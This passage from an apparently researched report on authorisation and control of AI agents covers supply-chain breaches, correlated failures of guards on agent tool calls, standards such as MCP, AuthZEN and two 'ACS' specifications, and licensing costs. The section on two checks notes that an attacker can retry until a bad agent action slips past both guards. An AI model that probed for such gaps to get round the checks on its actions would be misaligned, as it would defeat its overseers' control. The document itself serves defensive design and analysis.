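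Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce on 20 August, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. Google disabled the link between Drift and Workspace after discovering that the email tokens were affected. On 28 August, Google advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in Drift as potentially compromised.

Workday, one of the companies that used Drift, learned of the problem on 23 August. It disconnected the app, cancelled the tokens and began checking which of its own suppliers used Drift. The last step is easy to forget, but a company also depends on its suppliers' suppliers. It probably has no contract with them and may not know who they are.

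Drift was a component that Workday could remove without replacing Salesforce. But hundreds of companies had given this one supplier broad access to their records, so for the people whose data the intruder took, the effect was much like that of a break-in at a platform.

### Agent software and MCP servers in 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives developers access to many language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, tampered versions of it appeared on PyPI, the public repository where programmers download Python packages. In LiteLLM's *Security Update*, the maintainers say they believe the compromise came through Trivy, a security scanner they used when building their software.

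The maintainers report that the versions were available for about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* reports three hours. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) puts the reach at more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, the automated processes that build and test programs. Those numbers need confirmation, but a large reach is plausible in so short a time because many pipelines download the newest version of a package without human approval.

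PyPI blocked the tampered versions, and LiteLLM paused its releases until it had a new build process. The official LiteLLM container image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was not affected because it uses fixed versions of the packages it depends on.

Pinning software to one version also delays repairs. PolicyLayer's *MCP TypeScript SDK* describes a flaw in the official library for building MCP servers in TypeScript. If a developer reused one server object for several clients, a client could receive data meant for another. The flaw was present in roughly fifteen months of releases before version 1.26.0 fixed it. A company that had pinned an older version would have remained exposed until someone updated it. MCP servers from unrelated suppliers could also have had the same flaw if they were built with this library.

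The German web host Mittwald offered an MCP server that let customers manage their websites with an AI assistant. David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, summarises the company's account of a break-in through a flaw in that server. The intruder exploited the flaw on 27 October 2026, and Mittwald noticed on 4 November. The company counted 56 compromised customer projects, and only customers who had used the MCP server were affected.

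Mittwald switched off the server and revoked the stolen session tokens, while its customers' websites stayed online. It also disabled logins to its control panel for about two days, which presumably inconvenienced many people who had never connected an assistant. Each stolen token had given access to every project its owner could reach, so tokens limited to a single project would probably have kept the number below 56.

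The closest case on the platform side is the break-in at OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent and a hosted service called Console. Console stores a team's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other model providers so that programmers never handle them. This follows the usual advice to keep credentials in a few well-guarded places, but it gives an intruder one place to look. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that on 16 October 2026 an intruder entered an old Console system that OpenCode was already retiring.

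The breach affected 1.4% of Console users and did not involve the coding agent. OpenCode emailed those users and notified the model providers. But it couldn't finish the repair alone, because users had to create new keys and replace the old ones wherever they had used them. Console is much smaller than AgentCore or Agent 365, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen if an intruder got into either.

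A company can contain a break-in at a supplier faster if that supplier is replaceable. On the evening of 2 November 2026, Fireworks AI, which runs language models for other companies, told the software company Notion about unauthorised access. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that Notion cut the connection the next morning, deleted its files at Fireworks and suspended the analytics feature that depended on them. The intruder had obtained transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI from less than 1% of workspaces. Disconnecting Fireworks prevented further losses but could not retrieve the transcripts already taken. Notion didn't have a confirmed list of the stolen data until 8 November.

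How quickly a repair reaches everyone seems to depend more on who runs the software than on whether it is modular. Microsoft fixed Entra for all its customers at once. Drift was only a component, but Salesloft and Salesforce could still cancel all its Salesforce tokens in a single day. Each organisation using LiteLLM or the MCP library, however, had to find and update its own copies. A modular stack made of hosted services could therefore get repairs almost as quickly as a platform.

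### When two checks miss the same action

If a guard beside the model and a gateway in front of the tool each miss 5% of bad actions, and their misses are independent, 0.25% of bad actions (0.05 × 0.05) get past both.

They are unlikely to be fully independent. Both checks might rely on the same false tool argument, or use the same content filter. Let p be the share of bad actions that each check misses, and let β be the share of those misses that come from a common cause. The share that both checks miss is then:

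βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If a fifth of the misses have a common cause, this comes to 0.2 × 0.05 + (0.8 × 0.05)², or 1.16%, more than four times the figure for independent misses. All the inputs are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured β for agent controls.

| Arrangement | Bad actions missed per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| One check | 500 |
| Two independent checks | 25 |
| Two checks, with a fifth of misses shared | 116 |
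| Three checks, with a fifth of misses shared by all | 101 |
| Two checks, with a tenth of misses shared | 70 |

The second check is still worth having, because it reduces the misses from 500 to 116. But a third check of the same sort removes only 15 more. The company can't get below 100 misses by adding checks, because every check misses those 100 actions for the same reason. Halving the shared misses is more effective than adding the third check.

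Using a second supplier can reduce β, but it doesn't always. WorkOS and AWS were different companies and still went down together. Conversely, a single platform could offer two checks with little in common, such as a Cedar rule about the amount of a payment and a content filter that reads the message. To estimate β, a buyer would need to know where each check gets its facts, which libraries it uses and where it runs.

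Deliberate attacks may be worse than the formula implies, because it assumes that bad actions arrive at random. An attacker can keep trying until something gets past both checks, and may need only one of the 116.

### Monoculture against economy of mechanism

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Bace and colleagues (2003) compared the world's reliance on Microsoft software to a monoculture, a field planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. They argued that if nearly every computer runs the same operating system, one attack can spread to nearly all of them. They also blamed Microsoft for tying its products together so tightly that they became too complex to secure. The trade group that published the paper had a stake in the conclusion because it had opposed Microsoft in antitrust disputes, but readers can still judge the reasoning on its merits.

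The monoculture argument is mainly about risk to society as a whole. If every bank uses the same agent platform, a single flaw could stop payments everywhere, so regulators have good reason to worry. An individual bank might still choose the common platform because it expects faster repairs and more scrutiny from researchers. A bank benefits from using a different platform mainly when attackers prefer the popular one, which they often do.

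Saltzer and Schroeder's economy of mechanism counts against adding suppliers just for the sake of variety. Both ideas can claim support from the incidents:

| Incident | Did many customers share the part that failed? | Would fewer or simpler parts have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Entra ID | Yes, nearly every tenant | Yes, the flaw involved an older interface |
| AWS outage | Yes, thousands of sites and apps | Probably, since redundant copies interfered with each other |
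| Salesloft Drift | Yes, potentially over 700 organisations | Yes, for customers who could do without the integration |
| LiteLLM | Yes, if the published figures are right | Possibly, since the tampering apparently came through an extra build tool |
| Mittwald | Only those who had connected an assistant | Yes, customers who hadn't connected one kept their tokens |
| OpenCode | Only 1.4% of Console users | Yes, the intruder entered a system due for removal |

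The middle column supports the monoculture argument, though the shared part was a component about as often as a platform. The right-hand column is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing any failed part would have prevented its failure. The most convincing entries are Entra and OpenCode, because in both cases the owner had decided the part was unnecessary before it caused harm. Microsoft was phasing out its use of the old tokens, and OpenCode was retiring the system the intruder entered.

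Variety helps when two components check the same action, because a bad action gets through only if both miss it. It helps much less when each component can approve or stop an action on its own, because every added component is another way to fail. A company could reasonably use a single identity provider and as few integrations as possible, then buy a second check on large payments from a supplier that uses a different cloud and takes the payment limit from the company's own finance system.

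## Do components from different makers work together today?

A bank that buys its second payment check from another supplier has to connect it to its existing gateway, identity provider and log. Components from different makers can already work together to log a user in, exchange tokens and send requests to a policy engine in a standard format, and vendors have demonstrated these steps in public. Vendors agree much less on what the permissions in a token mean. Nobody seems to have published a test of a complete stack for agents, from the user's approval to the audit record.

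### Twenty-four adapters or ten

Suppose a market has six agent frameworks (the libraries developers use to build agents) and four policy engines. Without a common interface, making every framework work with every engine takes 6 × 4 = 24 adapters. With a common interface, each product needs only one adapter, so 6 + 4 = 10 are enough.

| Frameworks | Engines | Adapters without a common interface | Adapters with one |
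|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 10 |
| 12 | 8 | 96 | 20 |

The saving goes mostly to the market as a whole. A company with six frameworks and one engine would need seven adapters instead of six, so it benefits only if vendors write the adapters or it later adds another engine.

Microsoft, which is promoting an interface of its own, says that OpenAI's Agents SDK, Semantic Kernel, LangChain and Anthropic's tool-use callbacks each give developers a different way to attach a check. Without a common interface, it says, a company that uses several of them has to rewrite the same policy for each.

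The arithmetic also holds only if the interface covers everything the two products need to exchange. An AuthZEN request has a context field that could hold the sensitivity label from the analyst's session. But if the gateway sends that label as `session_label` and the engine's rules read `sensitivity`, somebody still has to write a translation for that pair of products.

### One scope with two meanings

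Two systems agree on format if each can read and verify what the other sends. They agree on meaning if they also draw the same conclusion about what it permits. Suppose a traveller's employer and a travel agency both use a scope called `travel:book`, but define it differently:

| Action | Employer's definition | Agency's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Book an economy flight for $847 | Permitted | Permitted |
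| Book a business-class flight for $4,000 | Not permitted | Permitted |
| Book a hotel | Not permitted | Permitted |
| Cancel an existing booking | Not permitted | Permitted |

The agent presents a token with this scope. The signature is genuine, the token has not expired and it names the agency as its recipient, so the agency accepts it. The agent can now book a hotel that the employer never approved, even though both companies' software works as designed.

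The same thing can happen inside one company. Suppose a policy engine expects amounts in cents and has a ceiling of 150,000, or $1,500. If the gateway sends dollars, a $20,000 charge arrives as 20,000, and the engine treats it as $200 and allows it. A mismatch in action names is usually safer, because an engine that denies by default will refuse any action its rules don't name.

Standards writers mostly leave the meaning of permissions undefined on purpose. Kasselman and colleagues exclude the policy model and its format from their framework and advise against standardising them there, because policies depend on each organisation's risks and regulations. This is reasonable, since a hospital and an airline need largely different permissions. But the employer and the agency then have to agree on what `travel:book` means, either in a contract or through an industry body.

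### Why attenuation stops at the company's border

A newer extension of OAuth lets an agent carry a user's identity from one organisation to another. It is called the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG, and MCP has adopted it in an extension for enterprises. For the traveller, it would work like this:

1. She logs in with her employer's identity provider, and the agent receives a signed record of the login.
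2. The agent exchanges this record for a signed grant addressed to the travel agency's authorisation server.
3. The agency's server verifies the grant and issues an access token of its own.
4. The agent uses that token to call the agency's MCP server.

The traveller logs in only once, and her employer can decide which outside services its agents may reach. But in step 3 the agency decides what its token permits, and the employer can't easily check that decision.

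Attenuation requires that the agency's token permit only actions the employer has already authorised. A computer can check this only if the token and the employer's authorisation use the same vocabulary. Otherwise, someone has to translate the employer's terms into the agency's, and the computer checks the token against that translation. If "economy flights up to $1,500" is translated as `travel:book`, the check succeeds even though the permission has grown to include hotels. No general standard supplies this translation, and Tallam's intersection of permissions has the same limitation because it also compares names.

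Some limits are easier to translate than others. The two companies could agree on an amount, a currency and a date, and they could then use a token format such as Biscuit to prove that nobody had loosened those limits. "Economy" is harder to agree on because airlines sell it with different conditions, and "only what this trip requires" is harder still. Surapani and colleagues call this kind of problem a semantic delegation gap.

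Governments have the same difficulty. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports an assessment that Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank presented in November 2026. She examined how well existing infrastructure can answer the questions a public service should ask before it lets an agent act:

| Question | Rating |
|---|---|
| Who is the person approving the action? | Strong |
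| On whose behalf is the agent acting? | Partial |
| May this person represent this company? | Weak |
| Does this particular action fall within the agent's authority? | "To be built" |

Eichholtzer wants every grant of authority to record, among other things, who gave it, which acts it permits, its limits and whether the holder may pass it on. A service could then find the facts for the attenuation check in one place, but it would still need a shared list of acts. A country can provide such a list more easily than two companies. In Finland, online services can already use the Suomi.fi system to check in real time whether someone may act for another person or organisation.

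### Published standards, drafts and project specifications

A published standard has a fixed text approved by a standards body. An Internet-Draft lasts at most six months unless its authors renew it, and they can change it at any time. A project specification is a document published by a technology's own maintainers. Popularity is a poor guide to status. MCP, for example, has several million downloads a month but is a project specification.

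| Effort | Status | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Published standard | Widely deployed |
| OAuth 2.1 | Internet-Draft | At draft 15 or later |
| MCP | Project specification | Latest major revision dated 28 July 2026 |
| AuthZEN 1.0 | OpenID Foundation specification, probably final | Certification programme under way, with drafts for MCP tools and human approval |
| Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), by Kasselman and colleagues | Internet-Draft | Version 03, which expires on 7 January 2027 |
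| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Government programme | Supports standards work by others |
| Concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre | Draft for comment | Comments received and summarised |
| China's standard on agent interconnection | National standard in seven parts | Announced, but exact status unclear |

MCP's authorisation rules depend on OAuth 2.1, as Booth and colleagues noted in February 2026. OAuth 2.1 is a draft, but this is less worrying because it mostly combines OAuth 2.0 with later security advice.

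Revisions to MCP cause more practical problems. Anthropic created the protocol, and the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now governs it. This should make it harder for one company to change the protocol for its own benefit, but the protocol still changes. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up. Two products can therefore both support MCP but follow different versions of its rules.

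Members were due to finish voting on AuthZEN version 1.0 in early January 2026. The vote probably passed, since by that summer Olivier was calling AuthZEN a standard and mentioned a programme for certifying products. The parts that matter most for agents are less settled, because the profile that lets a gateway check whether an MCP tool call is allowed and the profile for human approvals were both working group drafts.

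The AIMS draft has even less formal standing, because no IETF working group has adopted it. ID-JAG is further along because the OAuth working group has adopted it, but it is also still a draft.

In the United States, NIST has two easily confused efforts, neither of which is a technical standard that a vendor could implement. Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) explains that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security. NIST's cybersecurity centre separately published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which proposes to build and document example systems from commercial products.

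The concept paper has since drawn about 650 emailed responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. NIST has published a summary of them and decided to look at consumer as well as business uses. Ryan Galluzzo, one of the paper's authors, said that standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts this kind of work. He also said that more respondents favoured adapting existing standards than designing new ones. The original plan left out external agents from untrusted sources, which are among the hardest to authorise.

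China's standard would go further by putting all AI agents under a unified system of identity management. Businesses could then connect standardised agent components to a common framework. Biometric Update's *'Age of agentics' prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, calls it both a plan and the country's first national standard on connecting agents. It is therefore unclear how much of it companies can use yet. If China and the IETF adopt different forms of identity, a company using both would need to translate between them.

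Work since August 2026 has mostly produced drafts and promises. In September, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* described ID-JAG support in Keycloak, an open-source identity server. This support matters because a grant used across companies is useful only if identity products from several makers can issue and accept it.

The identity company Okta announced the Blueprint Alliance the same month. SC Media's *Okta: Let's collaborate, not compete, on agentic AI security* lists Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce and CrowdStrike among the founding members. The only frontier AI developer it lists is Google. Members have committed to making their products work together through existing standards such as MCP and OCSF, the shared format for security events, but the alliance has yet to show results.

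In November, engineers discussed agents in several sessions at IETF 127 in San Francisco, including one on tracing what agents do with delegated authority. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring problem there and that much of the discussion was not particularly new.

Even if all these efforts succeed, some gaps will remain between them. Forrester reported in spring 2026 that Google's Agent2Agent protocol describes an agent with an "agent card", IBM's protocol uses a manifest and Microsoft has its own registry. It found no mature standard that lets one description follow an agent from development into production, and no standard message for telling every platform that an agent has lost access to a tool. Forrester concluded that integrating the standards was "nobody's job yet". The Blueprint Alliance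 might take on that job, but companies still have to do much of it by hand.

### Two specifications called ACS

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification and the Agent Control Standard from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, are both abbreviated to ACS. Both specify where an agent's runtime should stop and check whether a policy allows it to continue, so a vendor that advertises "ACS support" could mean either.

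Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, co-created the Agent Control Standard. He and a Zenity colleague were coordinating work on the standard when it launched, according to CIO Influence's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*, which reproduces the launch announcement. The standard has since become part of OWASP's project on generative AI security.

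| | Microsoft's specification | OWASP's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Started by | Microsoft | Bargury and others, with Zenity coordinating |
| Where it checks | Eight points, from startup to shutdown | Input, tool calls, the move from planning to execution, stored memories, running code and calls to sub-agents |
| Verdicts | Allow, warn, deny or escalate, with redaction as an added effect | Allow, deny, modify |
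| Records of activity | Mostly left to Microsoft's wider governance toolkit | Extensions to OpenTelemetry and OCSF |
| Inventory of an agent's parts | None announced | An "Agent Bill of Materials" that updates as the agent changes |

In its *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, OWASP promises controls that are portable across agent frameworks, which is also Microsoft's main selling point. OWASP's standard has a wider scope than Microsoft's because it also covers tracing and inventories.

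A policy written for Microsoft's specification could not always be carried over directly to OWASP's standard, or the reverse. A Microsoft policy can use "escalate" to send large payments to a manager, but none of OWASP's three verdicts is a direct equivalent, so the company would have to deny the payment and arrange the approval elsewhere. OWASP's standard has a specific hook for storing a memory. A Microsoft policy could check this at `pre_tool_call` if the agent stores memories through a tool, but not if the framework stores them internally.

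The two do not appear to be converging. Neither organisation's main description of its work mentions the other's, and neither organisation seems to have announced a merger of the two or a way to translate between them. CrewAI, which makes an agent framework, has endorsed Microsoft's version.

If each of the six frameworks and four engines supports both interfaces, their makers need 20 adapters, almost as many as the 24 they would need with no common interface. A single translator between the two interfaces would take less work, but it would work only for the checks and verdicts that have a counterpart in the other interface.

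### What the interoperability events tested

The OpenID Foundation regularly invites vendors to connect their products, often at summits run by the research company Gartner. The events so far cover several of the standards that a modular stack would use:

| Event | Tested connection | Participants | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner summit, December 2024 | Security warnings between products, using Shared Signals | 14 | Live demonstrations |
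| London, March 2025 | API gateways and policy engines, using AuthZEN | 15 | Live demonstrations |
| Wallet event, May 2025 | Digital wallets and the services that check their credentials | Enough for 224 pairings | 153 pairings tested, 90% successful |
| Grapevine, Texas, December 2025 | Identity providers and policy engines, using AuthZEN | 8 in the demonstrations | Working demonstrations, no failures reported |
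| Las Vegas, December 2026 | MCP clients, gateways, servers and identity systems | Not yet public | Due on 7–9 December |

At the Shared Signals event, a product could warn others that, for example, a user's session was no longer safe. The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Interoperability at Gartner IAM* lists Google, IBM, Cisco and Okta among the implementers. At the following spring's event, vendors connected different gateways to AuthZEN services, according to Biometric Update's *OpenID's AuthZEN standard gets star treatment at London showcase*.

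At the Texas event, once a user had logged in, the identity provider queried a separate policy engine to find out what the user was allowed to do, and engines from different vendors could respond. OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN shows enterprise readiness at Gartner IAM Summit* (2025) lists Curity, Gluu and Thales among the identity providers, and Axiomatics, Cerbos and WSO2 among the makers of policy engines. Another nine identity providers and nine policy engines took part in the wider programme. This is good evidence that a company can connect an identity provider to another vendor's policy engine. The test provides little evidence about agents, because it involved a person logging in rather than an agent calling a tool for someone.

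The foundation's account of the Texas event mentions no failures, but vendors choose what to demonstrate and have little reason to show a connection that doesn't work. The wallet event was more informative. The success rate in Biometric Update's *mDL, digital wallet spec interoperability demonstrated at OpenID event* implies that about 138 pairings worked, 15 failed and nobody tested the remaining 71, so participants had shown that about 62% of the possible pairings worked. Those products handle digital identity documents, so the figure can't be applied to agent controls, but the failures show that supporting the same specification doesn't guarantee a working connection.

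When two products fail to work together, it also isn't always clear which one is at fault. Biometric Update's *OpenID unveils first digital ID providers certified for VP, VCI interoperability* makes this point about the wallet specifications, for which the OpenID Foundation has since introduced certification. A vendor can now run a common set of tests on its own product instead of relying only on tests with a partner.

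The Las Vegas event is the most relevant to agents. The OpenID Foundation wants it to show that customers can mix MCP products from different vendors without losing any protection. Vendors had to sign up by 10 August 2026 and complete at least one successful test by 16 October. As of 4 December, three days before the summit, the foundation does not seem to have published any results.

The OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit Dec 2026 MCP Security Interoperability Event* (2026) sets a low bar for claiming that products work together. A participant succeeds by getting one tick, and a feature gets a tick if it worked with any one partner. In the plan's example, an invented client called SuperIDE fails to connect to an invented authorisation server called MegaIDP using a signed credential. MegaIDP still gets a tick for that feature in the final results table because it worked with other clients.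 A customer who relied on the table and bought both products would have a combination that had failed the test.

A blank box in the final results is also ambiguous, because it can mean that a test failed or that the feature wasn't tested. In their own submissions, vendors leave the box blank if the test fails and mark the feature "unable to test" if one side doesn't support it, but the plan's sample of the final results leaves untested features blank too. The foundation intends to publish the individual submissions after the event, so buyers should be able to look up a particular pair.

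The tests cover only part of the stack. When a grant passes from one company to another, participants check its issuer, recipient, type and signature, and whether it names the right client. They also check that the client obtained a token with the right scope, but not that both companies interpret that scope the same way. No participant acts as a policy engine or a log store. Gateways that only inspect passing traffic, without acting as an MCP client and server, can't take part. The test plan predates MCP's July revision and links to the one from November 2025, so a good result might not hold under the newer rules.

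Okta gave a smaller demonstration at its September conference, where an employee logged in once and Anthropic's Claude Code could then use her accounts at Atlassian, GitHub and Slack. The demonstration involved products from five makers, but Okta controlled the conditions. SC Media reports that the industry is only slowly adopting Cross App Access, an extension of OAuth launched by Okta that lets a company's identity system control such connections.

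### What happened to XACML

Software makers have had a modular standard for access control for more than twenty years. OASIS, an industry standards body, approved the first version of XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language) in 2003 and version 3.0 in 2013. XACML defined separate components for making decisions, enforcing them, writing policies and looking up facts. It also defined a policy language, a format for requests and answers, and methods for combining rules. In one of these methods, as in Cedar, any denial overrides every permission.

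XACML therefore standardised more than AuthZEN does, so in principle a company could replace both its gateway and its policy engine and keep its rules. Some large organisations with complicated access rules adopted it, and vendors such as Axiomatics built products on it. But it never became the usual way to write permissions. Many developers kept their checks inside their applications, and later engines such as Open Policy Agent and Cedar introduced their own languages.

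Reliable figures on XACML's adoption are hard to find, and so is a rigorous study of why it fell short. The usual explanation is that it was too cumbersome. A rule that takes a few lines in Rego could fill a page of XML, and a company had to move the rules out of its existing applications before it gained anything. OAuth solved a narrower problem that far more developers had, which was giving one program limited access to a user's account in another. XACML also left organisations to name and define most of the attributes in their rules, so even two companies that used it could have disagreed about what "may book travel" meant.

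XACML's successors are deliberately smaller. David Brossard, Axiomatics' chief technology officer and a co-chair of the AuthZEN group at the time of the Texas event, described a "strong evolution" from XACML to AuthZEN and ALFA, a more compact policy language. The standards Booth and colleagues are considering for agents include Next Generation Access Control, another access-policy standard, but not XACML.

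AuthZEN avoids much of XACML's difficulty by standardising only the request and the response. Vendors can support it without changing how their engines work, which probably explains why so many were ready to demonstrate it before the final vote. But a company that replaces Open Policy Agent with Cedar behind an AuthZEN gateway still has to rewrite its rules, a task XACML was supposed to make unnecessary.

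## What does it cost to change supplier?

A switching cost is money or work, such as rewriting rules for a new policy engine, that a buyer spends on changing supplier and would save by staying. Switching costs affect even a company that never moves, because its supplier can charge more. If leaving costs S and the company expects to use the product for T more years, the supplier can charge up to S/T a year more than an equally good rival before leaving saves the company any money. With a switching cost of $90,000 and three years to go, that is $30,000 a year.

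### What has to move

For agent authorisation, the cost comes mostly from policies, agent identities, tool connections, stored approvals, audit history and staff skill. Some of these are easier to take out of Amazon's AgentCore and Microsoft's Agent 365 than others:

| Item | Leaving AgentCore | Leaving Agent 365 |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | Copy the Cedar text and edit AWS's own type names. Dogwood rules also need a new event history | Rebuild the settings from Entra, Purview, Defender and Intune |
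| Agent identities | Create new ones | Create new ones, unless the company keeps Entra |
| Tool connections | Keep the MCP servers and register them with a new gateway | Mostly unchanged, because Agent 365 doesn't run the agents |
| Stored approvals | Ask users again | Ask again if the company also leaves Entra |
| Audit history | Copy the logs out of CloudWatch | Download the records from Purview |
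| Staff skill | Knowledge of Cedar is still useful | Little is useful elsewhere |

AWS doesn't mention an export function in its overview of AgentCore's policies, but a company can keep copies of any text it wrote. If an administrator wrote a policy in English, the company should save the Cedar translation too, since another model might translate the same sentence differently. It should also keep old versions of its policies with the logs, because a record that a policy allowed a payment is of little use if nobody can look up what the policy permitted at the time.

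Agent 365 has no single policy file to copy. Administrators can export some Entra policies as structured text, but these use Microsoft's own identifiers for users and applications. Developers who have added Microsoft's software development kit to their agents would also have to remove it from each one.

A company can cancel Agent 365 and remain a Microsoft customer. According to SAMexpert's *Understanding Microsoft 365 E7 Licensing* (2026), every Microsoft cloud subscriber gets agent identities, an inventory and basic usage figures at no extra charge. A company that cancelled would presumably keep these and lose the paid features, such as threat detection and data protection.

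Stored approvals are hard to move under either design. When the authorisation server changes, users generally have to approve access again, so a company with 1,000 employees needs some time from each of them.

### The $99 bundle

Agent 365 costs $15 per user a month on its own. It is also part of Microsoft 365 E7, a $99 suite that Microsoft presented in Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*. SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, gives these list prices for the parts:

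| Product | Purpose | Monthly price per user |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 E5 | Office programs with security and compliance features | $60 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | AI assistant | $30 |
| Entra Suite | Extra identity and network controls | $12 |
| Agent 365 | Control of agents | $15 |
| All four separately | | $117 |
| E7 | | $99 |

Licensing School's *Agent 365 GA announcement* explains that each licence belongs to a human user and covers all the agents acting for that user. A company with 200 agents and 1,000 employees who use them would need 1,000 licences, or fewer if some employees only use agents without the paid features.

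E7 saves 15% for a company that wants all four of its products. SAMexpert thinks the bundle makes sense only for such a company, but at the list prices it gives, E7 is also cheaper for a company that wants only three, if one of them is Copilot. E5, Copilot and Agent 365 cost $105 separately, so a company that wants those three saves $6 by buying E7 and also gets Entra Suite. A company with no use for Copilot would pay less by buying the other three separately for $87.

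These discounts also determine what a rival can charge. Suppose a company has already decided which other Microsoft products it wants, and needs something to control its agents:

| Other products the company wants | Cost without agent control | Cheapest price with Agent 365 | Highest price at which a rival costs no more |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | $60 | $75 | $15 |
| E5 and Entra Suite | $72 | $87 | $15 |
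| E5 and Copilot | $90 | $99 | $9 |
| E5, Copilot and Entra Suite | $102 | $99 | −$3 |

The company in the last row saves $3 per user by taking Agent 365. Suppose it values Agent 365 at $8 per user and a rival's product at $10. Even if the rival's product were free, the company would pay $3 more per user for a product worth only $2 more. It would sensibly choose the worse product, although its contract allows it to buy the better one.

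Actual prices can differ from these list prices. SAMexpert notes that Microsoft offers E5 customers an unpublished discount on Entra Suite, which could raise the −$3. Microsoft's promotions until 31 December 2026 lower it by cutting E7 to $84.15 for some customers with at least 100 users. That is less than the combined list price of E5 and Copilot.

Microsoft's argument for the suite is that customers "do not want multiple tools stitched together". This is a reasonable argument for a company that would otherwise pay engineers to connect them. That company may save more on labour than on licences. But the suite doesn't cover everything an agent needs. SAMexpert reports that companies pay separately to build and run agents beyond an allowance that comes with Copilot, for example $200 for 25,000 credits in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. A company can therefore pay Microsoft both to control an agent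 and to run it.

The supplier can also change what each licence includes. On 1 July 2026, Microsoft moved some security features for agents from two Defender products to the Agent 365 licence. A customer that had budgeted for Defender then had to consider buying another product to keep those features. SAMexpert earns money by advising customers on such complications, but its figures are specific enough for a buyer to check.

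### Slack, Cursor and access to other companies' products

A platform owner can also make someone else's component harder to use by restricting access to the platform's data or services. In May 2025, Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, changed the terms of its API, which other programs use to read messages. The new terms barred outside companies from copying messages in bulk or using them to train language models. Slack also limited new commercial apps outside its marketplace to one request for message history per minute, with at most 15 messages per request. At that rate, an app would need about 46 days to read a million messages.

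Slack said it wanted to protect customers' data. This is a legitimate concern, because every outside copy is another place the data could be stolen from. The new rate limit did not apply to programs that customers built for themselves, and Slack offered outside developers a way to search messages without storing them. But Slack's owner, Salesforce, sells AI agents of its own, and Glean, a company that sells search across workplace apps, complained that the terms would limit what customers could do with their own data.

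SpaceX bought Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, with a proposed cutoff of 12 November. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, citing contract violations by Elon Musk's companies. It also said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had violated those terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner.

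OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as the stated one, because its own coding tool, Codex, competes with Cursor. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He put OpenAI's share of Cursor's user traffic at about 5%, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

The cutoff never happened. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when 12 November arrived. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. The agreement keeps OpenAI's models available, adds its newer Astra models and strengthens the protections governing how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned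 Grok Build access to its models* reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

Customers still had three months of uncertainty. In August, OpenAI had also said it wouldn't provide future models to Cursor, so programmers who relied on the built-in connection presumably had to wait for Astra. Those with their own OpenAI accounts could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor after a cutoff. A company that wants to keep a component replaceable should therefore hold its own contract with the supplier where it can.

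OpenAI has itself lost access to a supplier's models. AI Central's *Access Revoked* describes how Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to its Claude models in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access because OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal comparisons before launching a model. These disputes were about models and messages rather than authorisation, but a supplier of identity or policy services could put a similar change-of-owner clause in its contracts.

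### What the modular buyer pays

A company with a modular stack has more contracts to negotiate and more connections to maintain. When the gateway's maker releases a new version, someone has to check that it still works with the policy engine, the identity service and the log store. A platform's supplier does most of this work and spreads the cost across its customers.

Component prices can be low, but they are hard to compare with a platform's. Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization* (2026), a directory of 16 products, lists Keycard's team plan at $500 a month for 100,000 transactions, plus $1 for every further 1,000. A thousand Agent 365 licences cost $15,000 a month, which would buy 14.6 million Keycard transactions. But Keycard checks requests and issues credentials, while Agent 365 also covers data protection and threat detection. Oso, also in the directory, costs $15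 per user a month on its growth plan, the same as Agent 365.

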